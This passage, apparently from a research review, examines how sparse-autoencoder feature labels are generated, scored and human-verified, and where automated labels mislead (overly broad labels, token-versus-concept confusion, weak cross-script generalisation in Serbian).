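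Researchers usually simplify these graphs by sorting related features into named groups called supernodes, which can take one or two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to GPT-5 mini. The model first wrote a new description of each feature from five activating examples and the feature's promoted and suppressed tokens, all taken from Neuronpedia. It then used the descriptions of the 50 most influential features to propose named groups, assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, and made a final pass to merge or drop groups.

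A supernode's name is therefore two steps away from the evidence, because GPT-5 mini chose it after reading descriptions, without going back to the texts. The name also depends on the graph's prompt. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, several southern states might share one group while Texas has its own, and another prompt could call for a different grouping. Copying a supernode's name onto a feature's card would turn a label for one prompt into a general claim about the feature.

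Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model had to pick out the group's member from ten feature descriptions, and in another it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate a member of the group:

| Groups | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
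| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's groups matched or outperformed the human groups, or came very close. But a language model wrote new descriptions of both kinds of group for the test, so the results measure the quality of the groupings, not of the names that people or GPT-5 mini had chosen.

The paper reports the explainer, the prompts, the number of examples and some sample descriptions, but a reader who has only the finished graph sees just a few names in boxes. To trace one of those names back to its source, that reader would need the list of features in the group, along with each feature's description and its five examples.

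### A dataset that names its explainer

The dataset card for nickypro's *SONAR SAEs* briefly explains where its labels came from. The labels describe the features of an SAE for SONAR, a model that turns sentences into vectors. For each feature, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, wrote a short description based on the ten sentences with the highest activations. It then judged which of twelve shuffled sentences, four with high activations and eight chosen at random, matched the description.

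Each feature's record contains its number, its top sentences, the label, the scores and the test sentences. In the sample record, feature 41816 has the label "sentences that include a lexical item referring to a cat" and perfect scores. Unlike a line on Neuronpedia, the record includes the evidence, so a reader can check the label without running the model. The record doesn't name the explainer, which appears only on the card for the whole dataset. Someone who copies a single record loses that name and the warning that goes with it.

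According to the warning, a high score should count as self-consistency, not outside validation, because GPT-OSS-120B both wrote and tested the labels. This is sensible but perhaps a little too strong, since the correct answers came from the SAE's activations, not from GPT-OSS-120B. Using the same model for both steps does make it less certain that a person or another model would understand the label the same way.

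Readers also need to interpret the scores carefully. A scorer that rejected all twelve sentences would have an accuracy of 0.67, and one that accepted them all would have an F1 of 0.5. F1 combines the share of accepted sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that are accepted. A reader can calculate both scores because the card gives the mix of four and eight.

### Labels as reasons for a decision

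A label's origin matters more when someone acts on the label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors of AI-written text for uses such as checking student essays and peer reviews. The classifier takes each feature's highest value in a document, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results. To explain a decision, it lists the features that contributed most, with their labels.

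Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote each label from ten documents, which could include some where the feature was inactive. The same model then used only the label to rank 50 documents by how strongly the feature should activate on them. The score is the rank correlation between this ranking and the true one. Dugan and colleagues call this a simulation score, but it isn't comparable with OpenAI's token-by-token scores.

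In the filtered version, the classifier uses only features whose labels score above 0.7. This is more checking than most users of labels do, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. On one test set, the filter lowered the AUC of the best detector from 95.9 to 95.3 out of 100. A person reading an explanation from this version knows that every label in it has passed an automated test, but not whether anyone has compared the label with the documents. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained, and some labels that barely passed would probably fail a second test.

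The detector's accuracy doesn't show whether the labels are right, because the classifier uses the features' values, not their labels. If two labels in the filtered set were swapped, every essay would get the same result, but some students would get the wrong reason for it. A student who wanted to challenge that reason would need the feature's number and the SAE it came from, as well as the label. Dugan and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so an auditor with those two details could collect new examples and test the label again.

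## When is a label human-verified, and is it then more reliable?

A label is human-verified when a person has checked it against the evidence about its feature and accepted it, whether a person or a model wrote it. Reviewers catch many features that have no clear pattern, which automated scoring tends to miss. But experts disagree about the same feature fairly often, so one person's acceptance is only moderate evidence that a label is right.

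### Four statuses

Who wrote a label and who checked it are separate questions. Together they give four statuses:

| Status | Author | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely machine-written | A language model | None | The two labels for feature 4121 on Neuronpedia |
| Machine-scored | A language model | A scorer's predictions | The labels in the filtered AI-text detector |
| Human-written | A person | Not necessarily any | "Plural nouns", in a set of expert annotations |
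| Human-verified | A person or a language model | A person's comparison with the evidence | A label that an expert accepted after reading the feature's examples |

A human-written label should count as human-verified only after someone other than its author has checked it, because authors have little reason to reject labels they have just written.

Few papers state whether a person or a model wrote the labels they borrow. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), which looks at features of models that grade summaries, states that gemini-2.5-flash-lite wrote every label from a feature's strongest examples and that the labels are not human annotations. Only 11% to 13% of the labels matched keywords for the grading criteria, and many were about numbers or code. Those labels may be correct, since the activations came from the last token before the model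 gave its grade. But nobody had checked them, so some of these features could concern summary quality and have bad labels.

Labels written by people aren't necessarily precise. In the expert annotations that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* reanalysed, labels average 2.98 words, and 73% have three words or fewer. A reader who knows the label is still, on average, about as uncertain about which feature it describes as someone choosing among seven features. Some annotators added an "except", which suggests they knew the short label didn't cover everything.

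A published human description can also be too broad. Attention heads move information between tokens, and researchers had described one in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this head on 150 texts from the Pile and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The original description came from a study of one narrow task, so it may still be right for that task.

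### What "verified" can mean

"Verified" often means checked by a machine. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained an SAE with 512 features on Pythia-12B's activations for about 26,000 exam questions. A language model, called the teacher, wrote each label from ten questions that activated the feature. The same teacher then judged whether the label applied to each of ten new questions, five that activated the feature and five that didn't. Sawmya and colleagues call labels with an F1 above 0.9 verified.

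With only ten questions, very few results can pass. If TP is the number of active questions the teacher accepts, FN the number it rejects, and FP the number of inactive questions it accepts, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Ten correct answers give an F1 of 1.00. If the teacher wrongly accepts one inactive question, F1 is 10/11, or 0.91, which passes. If it misses one active question, F1 is 8/9, or 0.89, which fails. Every score in the paper's tables is therefore either 0.91 or 1.00. Chance matters a lot in such a short test. A label that leads the teacher to the right answer 80% of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in four.

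One label with a perfect score is "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", which the tables list under chemistry. It may be accurate, because this SAE allows only one active feature per question, so each feature has to cover many questions, perhaps from unrelated subjects. But a person checking the label would probably have asked whether the feature belonged under chemistry. Sawmya and colleagues describe their procedure openly, so confusion would arise only if someone copied the label and the word "verified" without that description.

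"Blinded evaluation" can also be misread as evaluation by humans. The blinded judges in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which rated 75 features without knowing which SAE each came from.

Even a study with human participants may not verify any labels. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, had three people repeat the explainer's and the scorer's work on 30 features. Each person made 450 predictions, and these matched GPT-5 mini's 97.3% of the time. If the features were inactive on most of the texts, much of that agreement could come from both predicting inactivity, so the correlation of 0.74 between the human and machine scores is probably more informative. The result supports using GPT-5 mini as a scorer, but it doesn't make the labels of the thousands of other features human-verified.

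*From Input to Output* (2026) comes closer. Two annotators rated the plausibility of machine-written interpretations of 40 features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. They agreed on whether an interpretation passed for 92.5% of the features. Since two people can agree by luck, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

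A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here kappa was 0.826, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 57% of features by chance. They agreed less about how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs, with a kappa of 0.576. These 40 interpretations can reasonably be called human-verified, although a plausible interpretation can still be wrong.

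### The 2023 rating protocol

The best-known early protocol is the one Bricken and colleagues used in 2023 to compare SAE features with neurons. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, formed an interpretation of each feature or neuron from its examples and promoted tokens, and then rated it with this rubric:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the most active tokens | 0–5 |
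| Fit with the promoted tokens | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size | 0–1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth item doesn't apply when all the promoted tokens fit. Jermyn sampled from 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, and rated each sampled interval separately against his overall interpretation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

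The blinding protected the comparison between features and neurons, but not the interpretations themselves, since Jermyn wrote each one and then rated it, partly on his own confidence. An interpretation could also be wrong about the feature's output and still score 11, by getting full marks for everything except the promoted tokens. That is above the 8 that Bricken and colleagues considered quite interpretable. So the ratings are good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but they don't make the human-written interpretations human-verified.

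### DECODE: three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to extend human checking to a whole dictionary. The dictionary is an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384 features. Each feature has 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of its activations ranked by strength. It also has three machine-written labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label has a detection, a fuzzing and an embedding score.

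The system also measures how much the three labels agree. It splits them into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and gives more weight to groups with phrases from more explainers. If each label is a single phrase, the consensus score is 1 when all three match, one third when only two match, and 0 when none do.

The user's job is to put each feature into one of five categories. Kim and colleagues call the results "labels", but they are verdicts on whether the labels fit:

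| Verdict | Meaning | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The labels capture what the examples share | None |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Noisy Activation | The examples share no coherent pattern | SAE |
| Missed Syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a common prefix | Explainer |
| Missed Context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |

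The work has three stages. In the first, the user compares pairs of features with similar directions. One expert found that feature 13143 was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active only on "state". Both features' labels were accurate, so the expert could see that the boundary between the features was arbitrary only by reading the labels side by side. In the second stage, the user decides whether a feature's labels are adequate. In the third, the user decides what went wrong with the inadequate ones.

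The user inspects only a small share of the features, and their verdicts on these train a classifier that suggests verdicts for the rest. In the last two stages, the classifier uses 11 numbers that summarise each feature's scores, label consensus and activations. It doesn't use the examples or labels themselves. The screen shows confirmed verdicts as solid rectangles and suggested ones as striped. However, one button applies all the suggestions above a chosen confidence level, so a user can accept thousands of verdicts without looking at the features.

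Three researchers (P1, P2 and P3) with one to three years of interpretability experience each spent about two hours on the task. In each cell below, the first number is how many features the researcher inspected and gave that verdict, and the second is the total after propagation.

| Verdict | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Incoherent Splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
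| Noisy Activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed Context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |

Only 41 of P1's 8,403 Well-Explained features were human-verified, so marking them all as human-verified would be false for the rest. The rare verdicts are especially fragile because they started from so few examples. Missed Syntax grew from three examples to 70 in P1, and from six to 1,187 in P2.

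All three experts found that noisy features are far more common than bad labels for good features. This matters because a better prompt for the explainer wouldn't fix a noisy feature.

### How good were the verdicts?

To measure quality, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had inspected and given a final verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the authors judged each feature without seeing the experts' verdicts, and the author then read Claude's reasons before choosing the final answer. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. The experts didn't have time for such a careful reading, but it was done by one person with a language model's help, and Kim and colleagues don't treat it as ground truth.

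The measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the five verdicts' F1 scores. The two rarest verdicts cover only 27 features in the reference set but have two fifths of the weight in the score.

| Source of the verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule based on scores and similarity alone | 0.36 |
| Manual verdicts, one expert | 0.60, 0.65, 0.63 |
| Propagated verdicts, one expert | 0.29, 0.23, 0.25 |
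| One expert's whole session | 0.40, 0.37, 0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

Manual verdicts were much better than the score-only rule, and propagated verdicts were worse than the rule. The comparison is a little unfair to propagation because the reference set contains only features that the system showed to experts, and it deliberately shows them ambiguous ones. A random sample might have been easier. The classifier's inputs may also have contributed. It had to imitate P1's and P3's verdicts largely from the automated scores, but P1 ignored those scores and P3 said they had little influence.

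Pooling the three experts' verdicts reaches 0.62 mainly because it replaces propagated verdicts with manual ones. Every feature in the reference set has a manual verdict from at least one expert, so pooling leaves no propagated verdicts, and the result is about the same as for one expert's manual verdicts. Across the three sessions, replacing propagated verdicts with manual ones produced a net gain of 158 correct verdicts, while majority voting added nine. Voting could only affect the 33 features that more than one expert had inspected, so this study doesn't settle how much a second opinion helps.

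Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, and most disagreements were about how strict to be when choosing between Well-Explained and Noisy Activation. The counts imply that each pair had only 16 to 25 of these features in common, so the kappas are rough estimates.

The clearest advantage of human judgment was in rejecting noisy features. The score-only rule correctly identified only 10% of them and passed 58% as Well-Explained, while the experts' sessions, even with propagation, correctly identified 67% to 87%. However, the sessions identified only 55% to 75% of the Well-Explained features, compared with 84% for the rule. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for someone who needs a short list of labels to rely on.

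A Well-Explained verdict applies to a feature's three labels together. It can't simply be copied to the card for one label, because two good labels may have made up for a vague third.

### Reading the machine's label first

P2 read the phrases that the three labels had in common before reading the examples, while P1 and P3 usually formed their own idea first. For feature 10361, the shared phrase was "missing". P2 searched the examples for that pattern, found few matches and rejected the labels. In the third stage, P2 looked again, noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to Well-Explained. P2 reversed two other verdicts in the same way.

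Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to judge evidence in light of what one saw first. They recommend that such systems make users look at the evidence before the labels. This seems right, but the support for it comes from one person, whose manual verdicts also had the highest macro-F1 of the three.

All three reversals were labels that P2 had wrongly rejected. Anchoring might instead make people accept a wrong label because it sounds good. DECODE would have been unlikely to reveal such mistakes, because only rejected features are re-examined in the third stage.

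### When experts wrote the labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a 2026 post on LessWrong, reached what looks like the opposite result. They began by judging the labels that Delphi, the open-source pipeline, produced for the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They found 19 of the 50 labels, or 38%, faulty:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input to features that are better explained by their effect on the output.
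- Three were unclear or too long. One took 89 words to describe times and dates in announcements of formal events.
- Two were factually wrong. One described "short substrings" when the feature was active on tokens ending in "u".

The 38% therefore measures how often labels fell short of a demanding standard. Only 4% were wrong in the plainest sense.

They then built an agent that could write test texts, run them through the model, force features to high values, score its own labels and revise them. It fixed some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi attributed one feature to the word "on", and the agent found that it was active on nouns related to television. For comparison, human experts wrote labels using Neuronpedia, where they could also test prompts and force features to high values. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine labels and scored all of them. These are the average scores on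 27 features:

| Label from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This exaggerates the gap, because the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages over all three tests. The experts averaged 68%, which is still clearly lower, and they had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

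### Why did the experts' labels score so badly?

Parkhamchuk and Payne take the result as weak evidence that the features themselves are the problem, because many may have no clean description. That could explain why all the methods score worse on features that are active on many different tokens, but not why the experts scored worse than Delphi on the same features. The gap was just as large on the simplest features. On five features with at least half of their activation on a single token, the experts averaged 70.0% and Delphi 89.5%.

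Perhaps the experts wrote weak labels. No second person seems to have checked them, and 27 features is a small sample. But human labels don't always score worse than a model's. In 2023 OpenAI found that human labels were better than GPT-4's, and Paulo and colleagues later found that a person and a model scored about the same. Unusually, the experts in this study wrote their labels to a strict standard, covering edge cases, weak activations and effects on the output.

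The scorer seems to have had trouble with those qualifications. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", but scored 59%. The two should have scored about the same, because a scorer that followed the expert's label would accept every text it accepted under Delphi's, and random inactive texts would rarely contain the other two phrases. The low score looks much more like the result of a scorer misreading a complicated label than of a bad label.

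The embedding scores support the same conclusion. In that test, no language model has to apply the label as a rule, and the experts' labels scored within two points of the machine-written ones. This support is only modest, because the embedding test was the one that agreed least with human ratings in earlier work.

The agent's behaviour is further evidence that labels written in a certain style score better on the test. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. In one run, it went through 45 rewordings trying to gain two percentage points. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

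Fuzzing has a separate problem. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, built test items with Delphi's current code and found that every inactive text had a mark at the same position, which only 4.3% of active texts shared. A rule using only that position would score 0.978 without reading any label, so a fuzzing score of 79% doesn't mean that a label is 79% right. But this can't explain the experts' lower scores, since the marks don't depend on whose label the scorer reads. The experts' deficit was also larger on detection, which has no marks.

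The most likely explanation is that the test favours short, simple labels like those that language models write, and that weak human labels contributed somewhat. Researchers could check this by having people do the scorer's job, as the annotators in *C²R* did, without telling them who wrote each label. If people predicted activations better from the experts' labels than from Delphi's, the problem would be the scorer.

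Neither study gives a neutral answer about whether human labels are more reliable, because DECODE compared human verdicts with another person's verdicts, and the LessWrong study had a language model grade labels that it had mostly written itself.

### What a human-verified mark should state

A bare tick beside a label would hide nearly everything that mattered in these studies. A useful mark would record the following:

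| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Label | The exact wording that the person judged |
| Verdict | Accepted, rejected or unsure, with the reason and date |
| Who | The person's name or role, their experience, and whether they wrote the label |
| How many | The number of people who judged it, and any disagreement |
| Evidence | The number of examples and their activation levels, any inactive texts, and any tests on new text |
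| Order | Whether the person formed their own description before seeing the label or its scores |
| Reach | Whether they inspected this feature, approved it in a batch, or never saw it |

The evidence field exists because people can only judge what they see. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that most human studies show raters only the inputs with the highest activations. Such a study can show that a label fits those inputs, but not whether it fits inputs with weaker activations or whether other inputs that match the label also activate the neuron. DECODE's experts also saw examples with weaker activations, but P3 wanted to type in new text and couldn't.

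The number of people matters most when they rate individual inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues paid online workers to say whether images contained clear concepts such as a lizard, and the workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If errors are independent, the odds that the concept is present are

odds after rating = odds before rating × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes votes − no votes)

Suppose one image in a hundred shows a lizard. If two of three raters say that a particular image shows one, the probability that it does is still only about 6%, although a majority vote would count it as a lizard. If all three say so, the probability is about 75%. This example concerns image models, but most features of language models are also rare, so the same problem would affect people who rate texts against a label.

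Other fields already keep records like this. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a dataset for training robots, stores each annotation's source, review status, correction history and the reason for any rejection. Its reviewers concentrate on samples that automatic checks have flagged, and the review status shows later users which samples the reviewers looked at. A feature database could do the same, leaving most of its labels unreviewed and marking them as such.

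For feature 10361, P2's entry might read: "One PhD student with three years' experience judged three machine labels, taken together, to be Well-Explained. The student read the labels first and saw 20 activating examples across all strengths, but no new text. The student initially rejected the labels, then accepted them after a second look." A verdict that the classifier propagated from P2's work would need a different entry, listing the classifier as author and "no person has inspected this feature" under "reach".

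## In what ways do automated labels mislead?

An automated label can cover text on which its feature is inactive, leave out text on which the feature is active, or describe the input to a feature that matters mainly for its output. The 38% of labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne judged faulty included all three errors. Readers can easily spot some of these errors on a card but can't see others, because the card's examples include only texts on which the feature is active.

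### Labels that are too broad

A label is too broad if the feature is inactive on much of the text that fits the label. The direct way to test this is to write such text and run it through the model. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEExplainer* for feature 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence written to fit that label, about putting a button inside an HTML container, gave an activation of 0. Their own label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a sentence about a comment in Dart code gave 135.5.

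In another case, GPT-5 labelled feature 31936 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The feature's activation was 0 on a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends", but 12.4 on a list of invented film titles such as "She Hates Paris". He and colleagues call the label a hallucination, but "Hates" fits it, so GPT-5 may well have described its examples correctly and chosen far too general a rule.

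Both successful texts exceeded the highest activation in Neuronpedia's records, which was 80.6 for the Dart feature and 3.0 for the film titles, so a maximum on a card is only the highest value in the text someone has run.

A detection test with random negatives would probably miss the error in Neuronpedia's label for the Dart feature, as in the earlier "seal" example. To catch it, the test would need texts about other kinds of programming that don't activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose negatives by similarity for this reason, and report that these negatives expose biases in existing labelling methods.

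They also gave each label several components, so an explainer doesn't have to find one vague phrase for a feature that is active on two kinds of text. A tree-based procedure then revises the label repeatedly. Both changes improved the labels in their tests.

A reader can often catch an overly broad label by looking at the examples. If every snippet is Dart code, a label about web development will look wrong to someone who recognises Dart. The label and its score alone would not reveal the problem.

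### Training an explainer on activations

SAEExplainer, the system that produced the Dart label, learns from the activations that its labels lead to. Its training has four steps:

1. Start with the instruction-tuned version of the model that contains the features. Put a placeholder in its prompt and add the feature's direction v to the activation h at that position, after the second layer. The direction is scaled to the length of h, so the new activation is h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v. The explainer sees no activating examples.
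2. Train it to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels for a sample of features, which teaches it what a label looks like.
3. For new features, have it write several candidate labels. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
4. Pair the best candidate with one that scored clearly lower, and train the explainer to prefer the better one. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 with the improved explainer.

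For example, one Llama feature was labelled "references to naval ships and their specifications" after step 2, and none of the texts written from that label triggered the feature. After two rounds of preference training, the label was about the building, commissioning and cancellation of ships, particularly Royal Navy ships, and all of the texts written from it triggered the feature.

The table shows what percentage of the texts written from a label triggered the feature. It covers the first of the two layers that He and colleagues tested in each model.

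| Labels from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

SAEExplainer did best, but on the two smaller models, replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude was enough to get most of the gain. SAEExplainer's labels still failed on roughly half of the texts, and on 73% for the other layer of Gemma 2 27B.

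The training may also push labels towards the opposite error. A candidate's score depends on its single most successful text, so a label that names one strong trigger can win even if it leaves out most of what activates the feature. The Dart label, for instance, mentions one particular file. The main tests also use texts written from the label, so they can't show what the label omits. EleutherAI pointed out a related weakness of such tests in 2024: a model writing examples for a label about "stop" might use only "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

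The method also takes more computing than an ordinary prompt, and He and colleagues have tried it only with an explainer from the same family as the model whose features it explains.

### A word mistaken for a concept

Sometimes a label names a concept when the feature responds to a word, or part of one. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main results of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B. Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it is also active on "coffin" because it responds to the token "coff". When they forced the feature to a strongly negative value, the model continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin", which it had written before.

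The same pattern appears in a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, which is also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another label refers to exposure to "hazards or influential experiences", but the feature is just as much about a photographer's exposure settings.

If a feature activates on the token "coff", its strongest examples could easily all be about coffee, because people write about coffee far more often than coffins. An explainer given only those examples would have no evidence favouring the label "the token 'coff'" over "coffee". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) suggests why SAEs might produce such features. A behaviour such as reasoning can take many forms but often comes with the same few words, such as "therefore". In a simplified model, a sparse code can keep the part of the signal that tracks these words and suppress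 the rest. A feature labelled "reasoning" might then be inactive on reasoning that uses other words.

Examples from the weaker activation bands might reveal that the feature also responds to "coffin", but only if the sample includes that word. Typing "coffin" into a site's test box would show the response, but the reader would have to think of trying it. Close negatives wouldn't necessarily help, because the feature is active on "coffin". If someone finds the second word, a label with several components could list both.

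These cases show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to be exhaustive or representative, and chose examples to warn against generalising from other people's successes. They also had successes. For example, feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and forcing its activation up or down changed the model's output as expected. The study does support the conclusion that a reader can't tell from the wording alone which of the two coffee labels to trust. Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found failures are enough for concern in safety-critical uses. This is reasonable for a monitor that depends on one feature, but less so for someone using labels to decide what to examine next.

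### Labels that don't tell features apart

Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with labels that mention coffee. Five of them are in layer 18. The labels suggest that each feature represents a different topic, such as café culture, wine and coffee, or coffee's cultural significance.

To test whether the labels were good guides, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten phrases to suit each of five labels, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. Each set of phrases should have activated its own feature the most. Two of the five sets did, compared with about one expected by chance.

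The test was poorly suited to the wine-and-coffee feature, however, because most of the isolated phrases lacked the context it needs. Other experiments showed that the feature is active mainly after words like "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". Its label misleads in a different way, by leaving out this context.

SAEExplainer reduced this kind of overlap. He et al. measured how often features with dissimilar directions had similar labels, using 2,000 features from layer 15 of the same model. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. In one pair, Neuronpedia's labels described both features as technical terms related to some kind of development, while SAEExplainer's described one as HTML and CSS elements and the other as code for filling and updating databases.

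A single card can't show that another feature has much the same label. The list of features with similar directions helps if the reader opens those cards and compares their examples, but it leaves out features in other layers.

### Right in English, unreliable in Serbian

A label can fit every example on a card and still be too broad, because the examples cover only some of the ways to express the concept. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other without losing information, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

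The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne looked for features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, since such features probably track meaning. A language model then removed those whose Neuronpedia labels described something other than content. A miss is a case where one of the remaining features is inactive on another version of the same sentence. These are the miss rates:

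| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the average for Serbian is 30.1%, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian one. In layer 16, the Serbian average is only 1.4 times the English rate. One of the features that failed, labeled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

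The fourfold figure probably overstates the difference between languages. The study included only features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian one, which makes misses in those languages less likely, and Karne treats the gaps as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The Cyrillic miss rate was 1.02 times the Latin rate in layer 16 and 1.35 times in layer 53.

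Karne also counted a feature as active only if its value was above zero at the last token of the sentence. If the athlete feature was active on the word for "skier" but off by the end, it still counted as a miss. The rates therefore don't measure how often a monitor that checked every token would fail.

The pattern is consistent with differences in the amount of training text. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in a large public web crawl, Russian 6% to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian also appears online more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. Karne doesn't establish that these differences cause the pattern.

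Better explainers are unlikely to solve the problem. The ratio between the scripts was almost the same whether Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash-Lite wrote the labels used to select features, and removing the label filter made little difference. The limitation is in the features, and the labels mislead because they omit it. Karne suggests giving explainers examples in several languages, or flagging features that behave differently on translations, but has tested neither.

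An automated check could miss the same problem. Puri and colleagues warn that if a feature is active only on English text, a language model may accept a label that names the concept but not the language, yet add the language's name when the text is in another language. The best clue is the card's dataset field. If it shows that the text was nearly all English, the reader has no evidence about how the feature behaves on Serbian text, however good the label looks.

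### Features that are inactive on matching text

The same problem occurs within English. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. To estimate it, they give GPT-4.1 mini 15 short examples with the active tokens marked, ask it to write ten similar texts, and measure the share that activate the feature.

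The prompt doesn't include the label, so a bad label can't lower the result. In early trials, including the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features with scores above 0.9 were inactive on every new text.

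For three of those eight features, the test may be at fault, because the new texts begin with the words that should activate the feature. A language model computes the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so a feature that needs preceding context has none at the start of a text. The original examples usually had ten tokens of context before the active one. Across the study, texts with little context before the target failed more often, though most still worked. This explanation doesn't apply to the other five features.

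The new texts did resemble the old ones. Some of the paper's authors rated the texts without knowing which ones had activated the feature. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate it to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

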